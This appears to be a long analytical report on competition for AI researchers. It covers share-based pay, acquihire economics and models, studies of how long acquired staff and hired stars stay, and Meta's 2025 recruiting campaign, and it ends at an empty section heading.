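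A coming listing adds to the appeal because it will make the shares easier to sell. While a company is private, it decides when its staff can sell and how much each person may sell. The sales it arranges can still be large. OpenAI and Anthropic employees had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI liquidity*. After a listing, employees can sell on the open market once the initial restrictions end. Fore reports that Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company announces its 2026 results.

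The engineer can also limit her losses by leaving. If the shares fall by 30% in the first year, her unvested shares are worth $1.05 million, and she can look for another job. If they rise by 50%, the same shares are worth $2.25 million, and she has a strong reason to stay. Being able to leave makes the share offer better for her than it looks in the last column. It is bad for the lab, because a fall in the lab's valuation makes its staff cheaper to poach, probably when losing them would do the most harm.

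Stock becomes less of an advantage in recruiting after a company lists. The average Anthropic option lets its holder buy a share for $2.91, and shares have sold for $83, more than 28 times as much. Shares granted at the listing price would rise by the same multiple only if the company were worth about $43 trillion. Anthropic can still pay new recruits very well, but it can no longer offer them the chance of gains as large as those open to its early employees.

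Google listed long ago, so it cannot offer researchers shares in a company that has yet to go public. This puts it at a disadvantage against OpenAI and Anthropic, and DeepMind staff have named unlisted shares at those two labs as one reason their colleagues left. Google can add cash, but matching the stated value of a rival's offer is not enough if a researcher expects the rival's shares to triple.

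### Less pay for the freedom to publish

Researchers may also accept less money for a job they like better, as the graduates who chose start-ups did. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, tested whether biologists leaving temporary research posts accepted lower pay for jobs that let them publish.

Many of the biologists had received several job offers, so Stern compared the offers made to the same person. This meant that differences in ability could not affect the result, as they would have if he had compared different people's pay. Suppose an outstanding biologist gets $120,000 and permission to publish, while a weaker one gets $80,000 and no permission. The first gets both because employers give better scientists more of everything, but comparing the two would make it look as if freedom to publish raised pay.

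Stern found that job offers with more scientific freedom, including the freedom to publish, came with lower pay. The opposite was also possible, because companies may let scientists publish to get earlier access to discoveries made elsewhere, and they might pay scientists more if this makes them more productive. The finding suggests that the scientists' own preference for publishing had the stronger effect.

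DeepMind may be losing this kind of discount. Its six-month embargo on some sensitive papers came with a tougher internal review. According to the Financial Times, as cited by Nolan, the review made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to research outside the company.

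DeepMind may now have to pay more to keep the same people, but Stern's estimates can't show how much more because they are based on biologists who worked two decades ago.

The departures are less clearly linked to the rules than their timing suggests. Zeki's researchers relied mainly on that timing when they suggested that the rules had weakened the lab's appeal. The former engineer who spoke to Nolan had a related but different complaint, about having to build products. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. Few of them can have moved mainly to publish more. Perhaps the new rules removed a reason to accept lower pay at DeepMind, so that money and shares in rival companies mattered more.

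### Amodei's refusal to match offers

Anthropic has tried to keep staff without bidding for them individually. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in 2025 that he would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He added that employees were staying anyway.

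Matching outside offers quickly becomes expensive if a company wants to pay equally good employees the same. Suppose Meta offers an Anthropic engineer $10 million a year, and nine colleagues are just as good. Anthropic could match the offer for one person and annoy the other nine, or spend $100 million a year on all ten. If it refuses, it risks losing one engineer. Matching would also give other employees a reason to seek outside offers.

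Amodei was able to refuse partly because Anthropic's shares were rising fast. An engineer who turned Meta down in the summer of 2025 may have believed in Anthropic's mission, but she also kept shares that have since gained enormously in value. His success in keeping people is therefore poor evidence that a mission alone can retain staff who are offered more money elsewhere. It suggests that a lab with good prospects can do without emergency pay rises, which is harder for a company whose shares are expected to grow slowly.

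By 2026 the same shares seem to have created a different problem. 新智元 reports that Amodei warned staff that people were increasingly joining for the money rather than the mission. The report is second-hand, but such a change would be hard to avoid. People who joined in 2021 accepted a real risk that their shares would be worth nothing, while those who joined shortly before the listing could expect a large gain whatever they thought of AI safety.

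Interviews may not be enough to tell applicants who share a company's beliefs from those who want the money. 新智元 repeats an unverified online story about an applicant who deleted his posts supporting open-source AI, practised calling it a security risk and got a job paying $1 million a year. Even if the story is false, any company that pays this much and asks about beliefs gives applicants a reason to rehearse. Recruits who came for the money may leave once they can sell most of their shares.

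### What researchers asked for besides money

Researchers who are hard to replace can also bargain over how their lab behaves, which pay records don't show. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how a small group of them challenged their employers in the autumn of 2026 over regulation, political donations and safety. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier".

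Researchers obtained some concrete changes, mostly at OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi they had helped move the company away from resisting regulation. Anthropic's researchers complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

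It is hard to know how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policy. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents, and had come to see some regulation as inevitable. The researchers' influence is clearest in Brockman's donation, since researchers had objected to that particular group. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

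The petition achieved less. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but that it thinks the rest of "pacing the frontier" has to happen across the industry. Open dissent also has limits. OpenAI fired three employees on 1 October, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

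A lab that accommodates its researchers on such matters may be able to pay them a little less, as a lab that allows publishing can. But researchers disagree with one another, so a policy that keeps one may drive another away.

### When rivals agreed not to recruit

Employees have this bargaining power only if other employers will hire them. In the years before 2010, several large Silicon Valley technology companies secretly agreed not to approach each other's staff, which created a natural experiment on what happens when employers compete less for workers. The US Department of Justice investigated, and in September 2010 Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar settled its case and promised to stop.

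In *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (2021), Matthew Gibson used salaries reported on Glassdoor to estimate the agreements' effect on pay. He compared how pay changed after the investigation at the companies in the agreements and at other companies. From the difference, he estimated that the agreements had reduced salaries at the companies involved by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an engineer earning $150,000 under the agreements would have earned about $159,000 without them. The agreements also reduced share bonuses.

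The method assumes that pay at the two groups of companies would otherwise have moved together. That may not be quite true, because Apple and Google were doing unusually well from smartphones around 2010 and might have raised pay faster anyway. The agreements restricted companies from approaching each other's staff but did not stop people from applying on their own. If rivals had stopped hiring from each other completely, pay might have fallen further.

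The estimate covers everyone at these companies, including people who never considered leaving. Competition can raise their pay because a manager who fears losing an engineer to a rival has to pay her more before the rival makes an offer. So an AI lab that starts recruiting heavily from its competitors probably raises their wage bills even if few people move. Amodei's refusal to match Meta's offers did not remove that pressure, because he was acting alone and his engineers were still free to accept them.

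An effect of 5.6% is tiny compared with offers of several times a researcher's existing pay. The agreements covered tens of thousands of employees, most of whom a company could replace at some cost. Very few people have helped train a frontier model, and a lab that is behind may value one of them at far more than an ordinary engineer's pay.

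## Economic models and statistical studies of acquired teams and hired stars

A lab that values such people highly can make each of them an offer or buy the start-up they work for. Economists and legal scholars have suggested reasons why companies choose to buy, even though part of the price goes to shareholders who will do no work for the buyer. Other researchers have measured how long the people stay and how well they work afterwards, though mostly at software companies and investment banks before the AI boom.

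### Why a buyer pays the shareholders

In California, a start-up's engineers can resign together and join Google a week later. Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, asked why Google would buy the start-up instead. They interviewed entrepreneurs, investors, buyers' representatives and lawyers in Silicon Valley, and concluded that the main reason is social. Coyle explained in Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012) that investors get something from an acqui-hire but nothing if the engineers leave on their own. Engineers who do so may find that nobody wants to fund their next company.

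*Buying Teams* (Sawicki, 2015) describes how a buyer splits its money between the engineers it is hiring and the start-up's shareholders, who usually include the engineers. Suppose a buyer will spend $10 million on five engineers who own 40% of their start-up. If they resign and join the buyer, they can ask for the full $10 million. If the buyer instead spends $4 million of it on the start-up's shares, the engineers get $6 million as employees and $1.6 million as shareholders. The remaining $2.4 million goes to the other shareholders, and the engineers in effect give it up to stay on good terms with their investors.

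Coyle and Polsky think engineers tend to underestimate this cost. Tax treatment can reduce it, because payment for shares can count as a capital gain, which the United States usually taxes less than salary. A sale also saves face, since the engineers can say they sold a company and their investors can boast that Google's founders "just had to have it", as Fortune's *Attack of the acqui-hires* (2012) joked.

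In *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024) doubt that the usual explanations for acquihires are enough. The tax advantage is legally questionable, and getting it may mean paying investors who would otherwise receive nothing. A wish to keep a team together doesn't explain much either, since companies often hire whole teams directly and buyers break up more than 20% of the teams they acquire.

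Sawicki offers another reason to buy a start-up, which is to get its patents. He traced the patents in 63 acqui-hires from 2011 and 2012 and found that they almost always went to the buyer with the engineers, even when the buyer discarded everything else. Hiring the engineers alone would not have transferred the patents. The buyer may want them as a defence against lawsuits, or to make it harder for a member to leave the team. But a company can also license patents without buying the start-up, which weakens this reason.

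### Removing a rival bidder

Bar-Isaac and colleagues propose that the purchase removes the employer most likely to bid against the buyer for the same person. The buyer then has monopsony power, a sole employer's power to hold down pay.

The basic model has one start-up, one employee and one large company. The employee's work is worth *vₛ* to the start-up and *vₐ* to the large company. She also values being at the start-up as much as extra pay of *b*, and she loses this benefit if she moves. Neither employer can pay her less than a minimum wage *w*. The large company wants only her work from the start-up.

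If the large company tries to recruit her directly, the two employers bid against each other. The start-up will pay up to *vₛ*, and she needs a further *b* to give up a job she likes, so the large company must offer *vₛ + b*. It will do so only if she is worth more than that to it.

If the acquirer buys the start-up instead of hiring the employee directly, it must pay the owners *vₛ − w*, the amount they would have earned by refusing. Nobody is then left to bid against it for the employee, so it pays her only *w*. Its total cost is *vₛ*, which is *b* less than the cost of hiring her directly. It saves this amount because nobody compensates her for losing a job she enjoyed.

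The table gives an example in millions of dollars, in which she is worth 3 to the start-up, her enjoyment is worth 1 and the minimum wage is 0.5.

| Her value to the large company | Method | Where she ends up | Paid to owners | Her pay | Large company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Direct hiring | Large company | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | Purchase | Large company | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3.5 | Direct hiring | Start-up | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
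| 3.5 | Purchase | Large company | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The large company prefers the purchase in both cases, and the employee is always worse off for it. When she is worth 3.5 to the large company, the purchase is also inefficient, because at the start-up she produces 3 and gets enjoyment worth 1, for a total of 4. She would even have been better off if the large company had never appeared, with a wage of 0.5 and a job she liked.

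The result holds even if the employee doesn't care where she works. Suppose she is worth 3 to the start-up but only 2.5 to the large company. If the start-up's owners refuse to sell and the large company then tries to poach her, the owners must pay her 2.5 to keep her and will earn only 0.5. A large company with all the bargaining power can therefore buy the start-up for 0.5, pay her 0.5 and make a profit of 1.5, even though she was more productive at the start-up. The start-up cannot do the same because it cannot afford to buy the large company.

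Direct hiring can still be cheaper if the large company needs only part of the staff, because buying the start-up means paying its owners for every employee. If the start-up has ten identical employees, each worth 5 to the large company as in the first two rows, buying it is worthwhile only if the large company can use at least eight of them. The model therefore predicts that acqui-hires will mostly involve small start-ups.

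Most of the result depends on the assumption that few employers can make full use of the person. If the example included a third company willing to pay her $3 million, the large company would have to pay her that much even after buying the start-up. The owners would accept only $1 million for the start-up, because keeping her would have cost them more. The total would be $4 million, the same as hiring her directly, so buying the start-up would no longer save money.

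The best AI researchers have many such bidders. In slides for a talk at Britain's competition authority, Nocke, Bar-Isaac and Johnson (2025) mention that in late 2023 OpenAI employees overturned the board's decisions by threatening to move to Microsoft. Real buyers also usually offer acquired engineers generous shares to stay, which would be unnecessary if nobody else wanted to hire them.

California's ban on non-competes has an exception for people who sell a business. The exception gives the buyer back some of this power over founders, because a non-compete can stop every rival from bidding for them.

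### Keeping talent from a competitor

Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, also ask why a company might buy a start-up whose staff would be more productive elsewhere. In their model, the buyer worries that a competitor might hire the staff. Either of two equal competitors can buy a start-up in an unrelated market, so neither needs to eliminate it as a future rival. Each competitor is either a good or a poor match for the start-up's staff, and knows only its own match. One discovers the start-up first and can make an offer. If there is no sale, the other can make an offer.

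Suppose each competitor earns $100 million and the start-up earns $10 million. Buying the start-up would raise a competitor's profit, before the purchase price, to $125 million if the two are a good match and $106 million if they are a poor one. A poorly matched company that pays $10 million for the start-up therefore ends up with $96 million, $4 million less than before. But if it doesn't buy and its competitor turns out to be a good match, the competitor will buy the start-up and the first company's profit will fall to $80 million.

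Holding back is worth $100 million minus $20 million times the probability that the competitor is a good match. The poorly matched company should therefore buy if that probability is at least

(10 + 100 − 106) / (100 − 80) = 20%.

Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. The staff produce less than they did at the start-up, and perhaps much less than they would have at the competitor. If the buyer had acquired technology instead, it could license it to the company that would use it best. But it doesn't own its employees and can't sell them on, so the best it can do is stop them from joining the competitor.

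The model has no separate wages. In its basic version, the buyer has all the bargaining power and pays the entrepreneur only what she would have earned anyway. If she can claim half the gain from a sale, she can hold out for what a well-matched competitor might pay later, and the probability needed for hoarding rises from 20% to 32%. It rises to 80% if she can claim the whole gain.

Benkert and colleagues also predict more hiring in good times and, if bad shocks are likely or tend to hit both companies together, more layoffs in a downturn. This is presumably because a company gains less from denying workers to a competitor that can no longer use them well.

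The two models differ on the effect of competition between buyers. In the model of Bar-Isaac and colleagues, another bidder makes an acqui-hire less attractive. In the model of Benkert and colleagues, a company makes the purchase because it has a competitor, though hoarding disappears when there are very many competitors. The results differ partly because Benkert and colleagues don't let the companies hire the staff directly.

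Hoarding also becomes less likely when both companies know about the start-up and can bid at the same time. The model therefore fits small, obscure targets best. The US Federal Trade Commission reviewed smaller purchases by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft from 2010 to 2019, and about 65% of them cost less than $25 million. Competitors will know about a neolab founded by a former OpenAI executive, and its founders can bargain hard. Hoarding could still appeal to frontier companies, because there are only a few of them and each could lose a great deal if a competitor pulled ahead. Outsiders would struggle to identify hoarding even if it were common, because it looks much like an honest purchase that went badly.

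### How long acquired staff stay

*Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) is the most detailed comparison of acquired and directly hired staff. It uses US Census Bureau records to identify 3,700 purchases of high-tech start-ups between 1990 and 2011, involving about 230,000 workers. Kim matched those workers with 1.6 million people of similar earnings, age and gender whom the same companies had hired directly in the same year. He left out founders and other very early employees, who might have had a say in the sale.

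In the raw data, 34% of acquired workers left in their first year, compared with 12% of direct hires. Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, gives 33%, from an earlier draft. The next table uses the matched sample. Its figures for acquired staff are the rate for direct hires plus Kim's estimate of the gap between the two groups.

| Gone by | Direct hires | Acquired staff | Gap in percentage points |
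|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7 |
| Year 2 | 35.0% | 48.6% | 13.6 |
| Year 3 | 51.7% | 60.7% | 9.0 |

The extra departures among acquired staff all came in the first year. Of the staff who were still there after one year, about 58% of those acquired and about 54% of direct hires were also there after three. The acquired staff who fitted worst had probably left by the end of the first year.

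Buyers lost somewhat more workers than the table shows. Kim counts a worker as gone in year 1 only if the buyer paid her nothing in the calendar year after the purchase, so someone acquired in November who left in February counts as having stayed. He also excludes the roughly 10% of acquired workers who did not stay with the buyer for at least two quarters. Counting them as losses would raise the first-year figure to about 39%.

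Kim argues that acquired workers leave more often because they did not choose their new employer, whereas someone hired directly from a start-up into a large, slow company has at least decided to accept it. To test this, he scored each company by how many of its past leavers had gone to young companies rather than established ones, and called a deal mismatched if the start-up scored higher than its buyer. Acquired staff in mismatched deals were about 8 percentage points more likely to leave in the first year than other acquired staff. Among direct hires, moving between equally mismatched companies made almost no difference to the chance of leaving.

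That supports his argument, but only about 56% of acquired workers were in mismatched deals, so mismatch explains just 4 or 5 points of the 21.7-point gap. Even in well-matched deals, acquired staff left far more often than direct hires. Not having chosen their employer may matter in ways the score doesn't measure. Buyers may also have dismissed people, since the records don't separate dismissals from resignations. However, acquired staff who left were about as likely to become unemployed as direct hires who left. Kim found no sign that buyers took a start-up's patents and then got rid of its staff.

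The best-paid acquired staff were no more likely than their acquired colleagues to leave in the first year, but they were 2.6 percentage points more likely to have left by the second, after allowing for high earners' usual tendency to stay. Kim suspects they were waiting for their first shares to vest, which often happens after a year. Companies that had made more acquisitions were better at retaining staff after a mismatched deal, but no better at avoiding such deals. The published version of his work, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found a smaller gap in departures between acquired staff and regular hires for people who had spent longer at the start-up, for teams whose founders stayed, and for start-ups that the buyer ran as separate units.

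Ng and Stuart's *Acquired employees versus hired employees* (2022) reached a similar result using more than 30 million résumés and two decades of purchases of venture-backed companies. Bar-Isaac and colleagues report its finding that acquired staff stayed for 1.75 years on average and matched direct hires for 3.1 years. The difference was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees, and departure rates were highest in critical roles, including technical ones. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart gave two likely reasons. People who had chosen a start-up may not suit a large company, and the sale may have given them enough money to leave.

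In a study summarised by Bar-Isaac and colleagues, Chatterji and Patro found smaller losses. They used press releases and internet searches to find 98 technology acqui-hires from 2009 to 2013. The average deal brought in about six people, and 90% of them stayed for more than a year, which is similar to the retention rate for Kim's direct hires. But the study had no comparison group, and companies may be more likely to announce deals that everyone is happy with.

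The type of deal could explain much of the difference. Half the start-ups in Kim's sample had more than about 42 employees, and buyers wanted many of these companies for their products or customers. In a six-person acqui-hire, the buyer wants nearly everyone, and most of the team probably knows about the talks. If Kim is right that people leave because they had no choice about being acquired, engineers who each agreed to a small deal should be less likely to leave. However, Stuart says that purchases made only for talent are not very common.

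### The cost of each person who stays

Departures raise the price a company pays for each person who stays. Suppose it buys a start-up with 30 people for $600 million, or $20 million each. If a third leave in the first year, 20 remain, at a cost of $30 million each. If 12% leave, as among direct hires, about 26 remain, at $23 million each. At Kim's three-year departure rates, the cost per remaining person is $51 million at the rate for acquired workers and $41 million at the rate for direct hires.

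Based on the first-year figures, an acquired team must be worth about a third more per person than a group of direct hires to justify the same initial price. It may well be worth that much, because 30 people who already work well together can start at once, without the time strangers would need, and some of the team might have refused to join separately.

How much the buyer loses when people leave also depends on the terms of payment. If half the $600 million is in shares that employees forfeit by leaving in the first year, ten departures save the buyer $100 million, and each remaining person costs $25 million rather than $30 million. The buyer does not recover money paid to the start-up's investors, even if staff leave.

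A simple average gives everyone equal weight, but the members of a research team are rarely equally valuable. Suppose three of the 30 account for half of the team's value and the other 27 share the rest equally. If ten of the 27 leave, the buyer loses less than a fifth of the value. If only the top three leave, it loses half, even though its retention rate is 90%. Ng and Stuart found that senior and technical staff are especially likely to leave, so the average departure rate probably understates how much value buyers lose.

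### Stars who changed employers

Even hires who stay can do worse work than they did at their old employer. The best-known evidence comes from investment banks, where analysts study companies and recommend which shares to buy. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) covers 1,052 star analysts at 78 American banks from 1988 to 1996. When a bank hired a star, the star's performance fell sharply, the surrounding team worked less well and the bank's market value declined. The stars often didn't stay long.

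CBS News' *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, a summary of that work, reports a fall in performance of up to 20%. It attributes 30% of a star's performance to the individual and 70% to the firm, including its reputation, technology and colleagues. Such a precise split is hard to believe, because part of an analyst's skill may be making good use of good colleagues.

*Can They Take It With Them?*, a later paper by Groysberg and two colleagues, found that the decline lasted at least five years on average. Stars who joined a firm with better capabilities or brought teammates showed no significant decline. Those who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years, and those who moved alone or to a weaker firm declined the most.

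Analysts' performance might decline somewhat after a move even if moving had no effect. Analysts become stars after unusually good years, which is also when firms are most likely to poach them, so an ordinary year afterwards looks like a fall. But this would also apply to analysts who moved with teammates, and their performance didn't decline. The difference between the two groups could still come partly from selection, since an analyst whose colleagues will follow her to a new firm may be better at the job in ways a ranking doesn't capture.

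In research summarised by the Spanish business school IESE, Matteo Prato and Fabrizio Ferraro found that hiring a star analyst can also draw resources away from lower-status analysts already at the firm and make their work worse. At AI labs, computing power is one such resource. If a new star gets a tenth of the chips set aside for experiments, other researchers have to run fewer experiments.

### What the new employer learns

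Studies of engineers are more encouraging for hiring companies. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) used the patents of engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones to study when knowledge moved with them. Knowledge was more likely to transfer when the new employer depended less on its own past methods, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the company's core technology.

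This is consistent with the work on analysts, which measured the stars' own performance. A recruit can be less productive than before and still teach the new employer something valuable. The gap between a recruit's own performance and the value of what she teaches should be largest when she moves alone from a strong company to a weak one, because she loses the support that made her productive but knows a lot that her new colleagues don't.

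*Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) measured how much of a recruit's knowledge spreads. It found that companies already cited a future recruit's patents more than similar patents before hiring her, so earlier studies that compared citations only after the move had exaggerated its effect. The paper instead compared the change in citations to the recruit's patents, from before the move to after it, with the change for similar patents by other inventors.

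By this method, hiring an inventor increased the company's use of her earlier inventions by 202%. The company still rarely cited any one patent, with citations rising from 0.014 a year to about 0.040. For a recruit with 50 earlier patents, that is an increase from less than one citation a year to two.

The recruit herself made almost half of the additional citations to her earlier work. Only about a third came from inventors at the company who had not collaborated with her. Her share stayed high over the years, although one might expect it to shrink as colleagues learned what she knew. The company would therefore lose much of what it had gained if she left.

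Such a recruit can also bargain for much of the value she brings. Singh and Agrawal quote the management scholar Margaret Peteraf, who wrote of a Nobel-winning scientist that "his perfect mobility makes him an unlikely source of sustainable advantage", unless something ties him to the firm. John Jumper's move from DeepMind to Anthropic is an example of such mobility.

### From software firms and banks to AI labs

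Kim's first-year departure rate is a poor forecast for an AI deal. The typical acquired worker in his study earned about $56,000 a year and had not chosen the new employer. In the deals that took the leaders of Character.AI, Windsurf and Inflection to larger companies, the buyers picked particular people and needed their consent, which should lower early departures. These people also had far more money and far better outside offers than Kim's workers, which should raise departures once their shares vest. A low departure rate in the first year would therefore be weak evidence that a deal had worked.

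Directly hired staff are a more useful comparison, because similar figures exist for the labs. About 65% of the direct hires in Kim's study were still at the company after two years, while SignalFire's retention rates for AI companies ranged from 64% at Meta to 80% at Anthropic. Frontier labs therefore don't seem to lose ordinary recruits unusually fast, despite the publicity about people leaving.

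The results on analysts probably apply more strongly to AI researchers in one respect. An analyst can do much of her work with a telephone and a spreadsheet, while someone who trains models needs thousands of chips, a large body of internal software and colleagues who know how to use both. A researcher who leaves a start-up with little computing power for a company with large data centres resembles the analysts who moved to better firms and kept up their performance. A researcher who leaves a leading lab for a richer company with weaker models is harder to classify, because she gains chips but loses colleagues and software.

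A temporary decline also does more harm in AI. Two bad years are a small part of an analyst's career, but a lab may replace its best model several times in that period. Labs therefore have a strong reason to hire people who already know one another as a group, even at a high price.

A lab that is trying to catch up may meet only some of Song and colleagues' conditions. Researchers who join to improve its main language model will work in its core technology, where the study found that engineers' knowledge was less likely to spread. But a lab whose own methods have failed may be more willing to drop them, making it easier to learn from new hires. The AlphaFold scientists' move to Anthropic fits the conditions better, since they brought expertise in biology to a company known mainly for language and code.

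Patent citations are a poor guide to how quickly a recruit's knowledge spreads inside an AI lab, because labs keep many of their training methods secret. A recruit who knows that a certain setting makes training fail can tell a hundred colleagues in one meeting, or correct it in software that everyone uses, without any of this appearing in a patent. Singh and Agrawal's estimates may therefore understate how quickly that kind of knowledge spreads. They are more likely to hold for tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which jumps in the loss are harmless, because the recruit has to be there when the problem comes up.

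## Case report: Meta's hiring campaign of 2025 and what followed

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed in the spring of 2025, and within months the company was rebuilding its AI work around people from rival labs. Because Meta already had plenty of money and chips and changed its staff very quickly, its campaign is the most direct test so far of whether a company can rebuild a lab through pay.

### Before the campaign

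Meta had been a leading maker of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, rates two of Meta's Llama 3 models as the best open models of their time but calls the release of Llama 4 "disastrous". Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a middling reaction to the Llama family from users and in independent rankings.

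Meta had already lost some of the people it needed. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Damien Sereni had recently left. He had led the team working on PyTorch, the software behind most large language models. Boris Cherny had moved to Anthropic in 2024 and created its programming tool, Claude Code. A former Meta engineering leader had also heard that several PyTorch developers had joined Thinking Machines Lab.

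Meta had no such trouble with engineers in general. It had the best ratio of arrivals to departures among the big technology companies, by SignalFire's count. But it ranked behind OpenAI and Anthropic in Zeki's 2025 ratios for research and advanced engineering staff, despite its hiring campaign that year.

### Scale AI and the first recruits

Meta's campaign began in June 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, according to The Next Web (2026). Alexandr Wang, who had founded and run Scale, became Meta's first chief AI officer at 28. He was not a veteran researcher, and Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes the choice as a bet that an outsider would bring urgency.

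Kan and colleagues put "investment" in quotation marks because they think Meta bought its stake in Scale just to get Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation lab. That may have been the motive, but the recruits cost Meta less than the full $14.3 billion, since it also owns nearly half of Scale. If the stake is now worth half its purchase price, the recruits cost about $7 billion.

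On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the company's AI teams into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs (Goldman 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org*). Jackson (2025, *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*) counted eleven researchers on the list of recruits Zuckerberg revealed: seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company. Four of the OpenAI recruits, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, had signed on a single Friday (Gurman and Wagner 2025, *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*). Kan and colleagues give a higher total of at least 14 researchers by the end of June, and add that Meta spent over $1 billion buying out the venture fund of the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

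OpenAI's executives said the departures felt as if "someone has broken into our home and stolen something", according to Gizmodo. Anthropic lost only one of the eleven people Meta hired. That fits its better retention in SignalFire's data, although it also had fewer people to lose.

After the first wave, Meta hired Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung and Zhiqing Sun from OpenAI, and by April 2026 five members of Thinking Machines' founding group had also joined. Meta could therefore attract researchers from the strongest labs, though what it paid them is harder to establish.

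### What Meta offered

Kan and colleagues describe pay packages worth several hundred million dollars and sometimes more than $1 billion. The best-known offer went to Andrew Tulloch, who left Meta for OpenAI in 2023 after 11 years and then co-founded Thinking Machines. The Wall Street Journal reported that his package could have been worth up to $1.5 billion, according to a Chinese summary of its coverage (杨, 2026, *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*). Meta disputed the Journal's description at the time.

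Even if the figure is right, it assumes the highest possible bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. For example, an offer of $500 million in shares becomes a "$1.5 billion package" if one assumes the price will triple.

Tulloch turned that offer down but joined Meta a few months later, in the autumn of 2025. Meta may have improved its terms, or Tulloch may have changed his mind about his start-up. Neither side has disclosed his pay, and it can't be inferred from the $1.5 billion, which was the reported maximum for the offer he refused.

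Few other refusals are public. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's staff were staying despite Meta's offers, but he didn't say how many had received one. The list of Meta's recruits doesn't show how often its offers succeeded. If Meta had approached 100 people and hired 14, the list would be the same as if it had approached only those 14.

### The first two months

By late August 2025, Gizmodo, citing WIRED, had reported that at least three AI researchers had resigned from the new division. Meta gave The Verge a different account, published in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. It said that only Ethan Knight had left TBD Lab, the group inside the division that works on its most ambitious models, and that Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal had never started there.

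The correction matters because retention is counted from the first day at work, so someone who agrees to join but never starts is not a retention failure. Such a case does show that a large offer can fail even after a candidate seems to have accepted it. On Meta's account, then, the early evidence was worse for its ability to recruit people than for its ability to retain them.

Business Insider counted at least eight departures from the whole division in under two months, according to TipRanks. Most were long-serving employees who had helped build Meta's core AI infrastructure, though some were new recruits. Meta replied that some attrition was normal for an organisation of that size. A few exits among hundreds of people would be normal, but the veterans who left knew the software and computing systems that the newcomers were about to use.

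Meta also nearly lost one of its most important recruits. The Financial Times reported that Zhao, one of ChatGPT's original developers, threatened to return to OpenAI and even signed the paperwork. Meta then gave him the title of chief AI scientist, according to four people cited by The Decoder. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that Zhao had co-founded the lab and held a leadership role from the start. The Decoder notes that this doesn't contradict the report that he nearly left. If the report is accurate, pay alone did not keep Zhao for even a few weeks, and Meta had to offer him status as well.

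### New leaders and old staff

Meta reorganised its AI teams again that August, as Goldman (2025) described in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*. The newcomers gained authority at the expense of people already there. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led the work on Llama, was not named head of any team. According to the Financial Times in *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, Chris Cox, the chief product officer, no longer oversaw generative AI because Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg. Meta said Cox remained heavily involved in its wider AI work. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, later left the company.

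In the same month Meta paused hiring across the division except for critical jobs. It said in a memo that managers needed to plan the next year's budget after so much growth. That reason is believable, and the pause didn't end the campaign, since Tulloch and others from Thinking Machines arrived after it.

By January 2026 nearly 30 people reported directly to Wang, a large number for one manager, according to an organisation chart in Mann and Huang (2026), *Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Researchers may like having few layers above them, and Meta's offers to recruits may have included a direct line to the top. But meeting each of them for half an hour a week would take Wang about 15 hours.

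The Ars Technica account of Wang's first year, based on interviews with his current and former employees and associates, describes him as starting to get results. It also reports criticism of his experience, early research problems and difficulty with the internal politics of a large company.

### Tulloch leaves after eleven months

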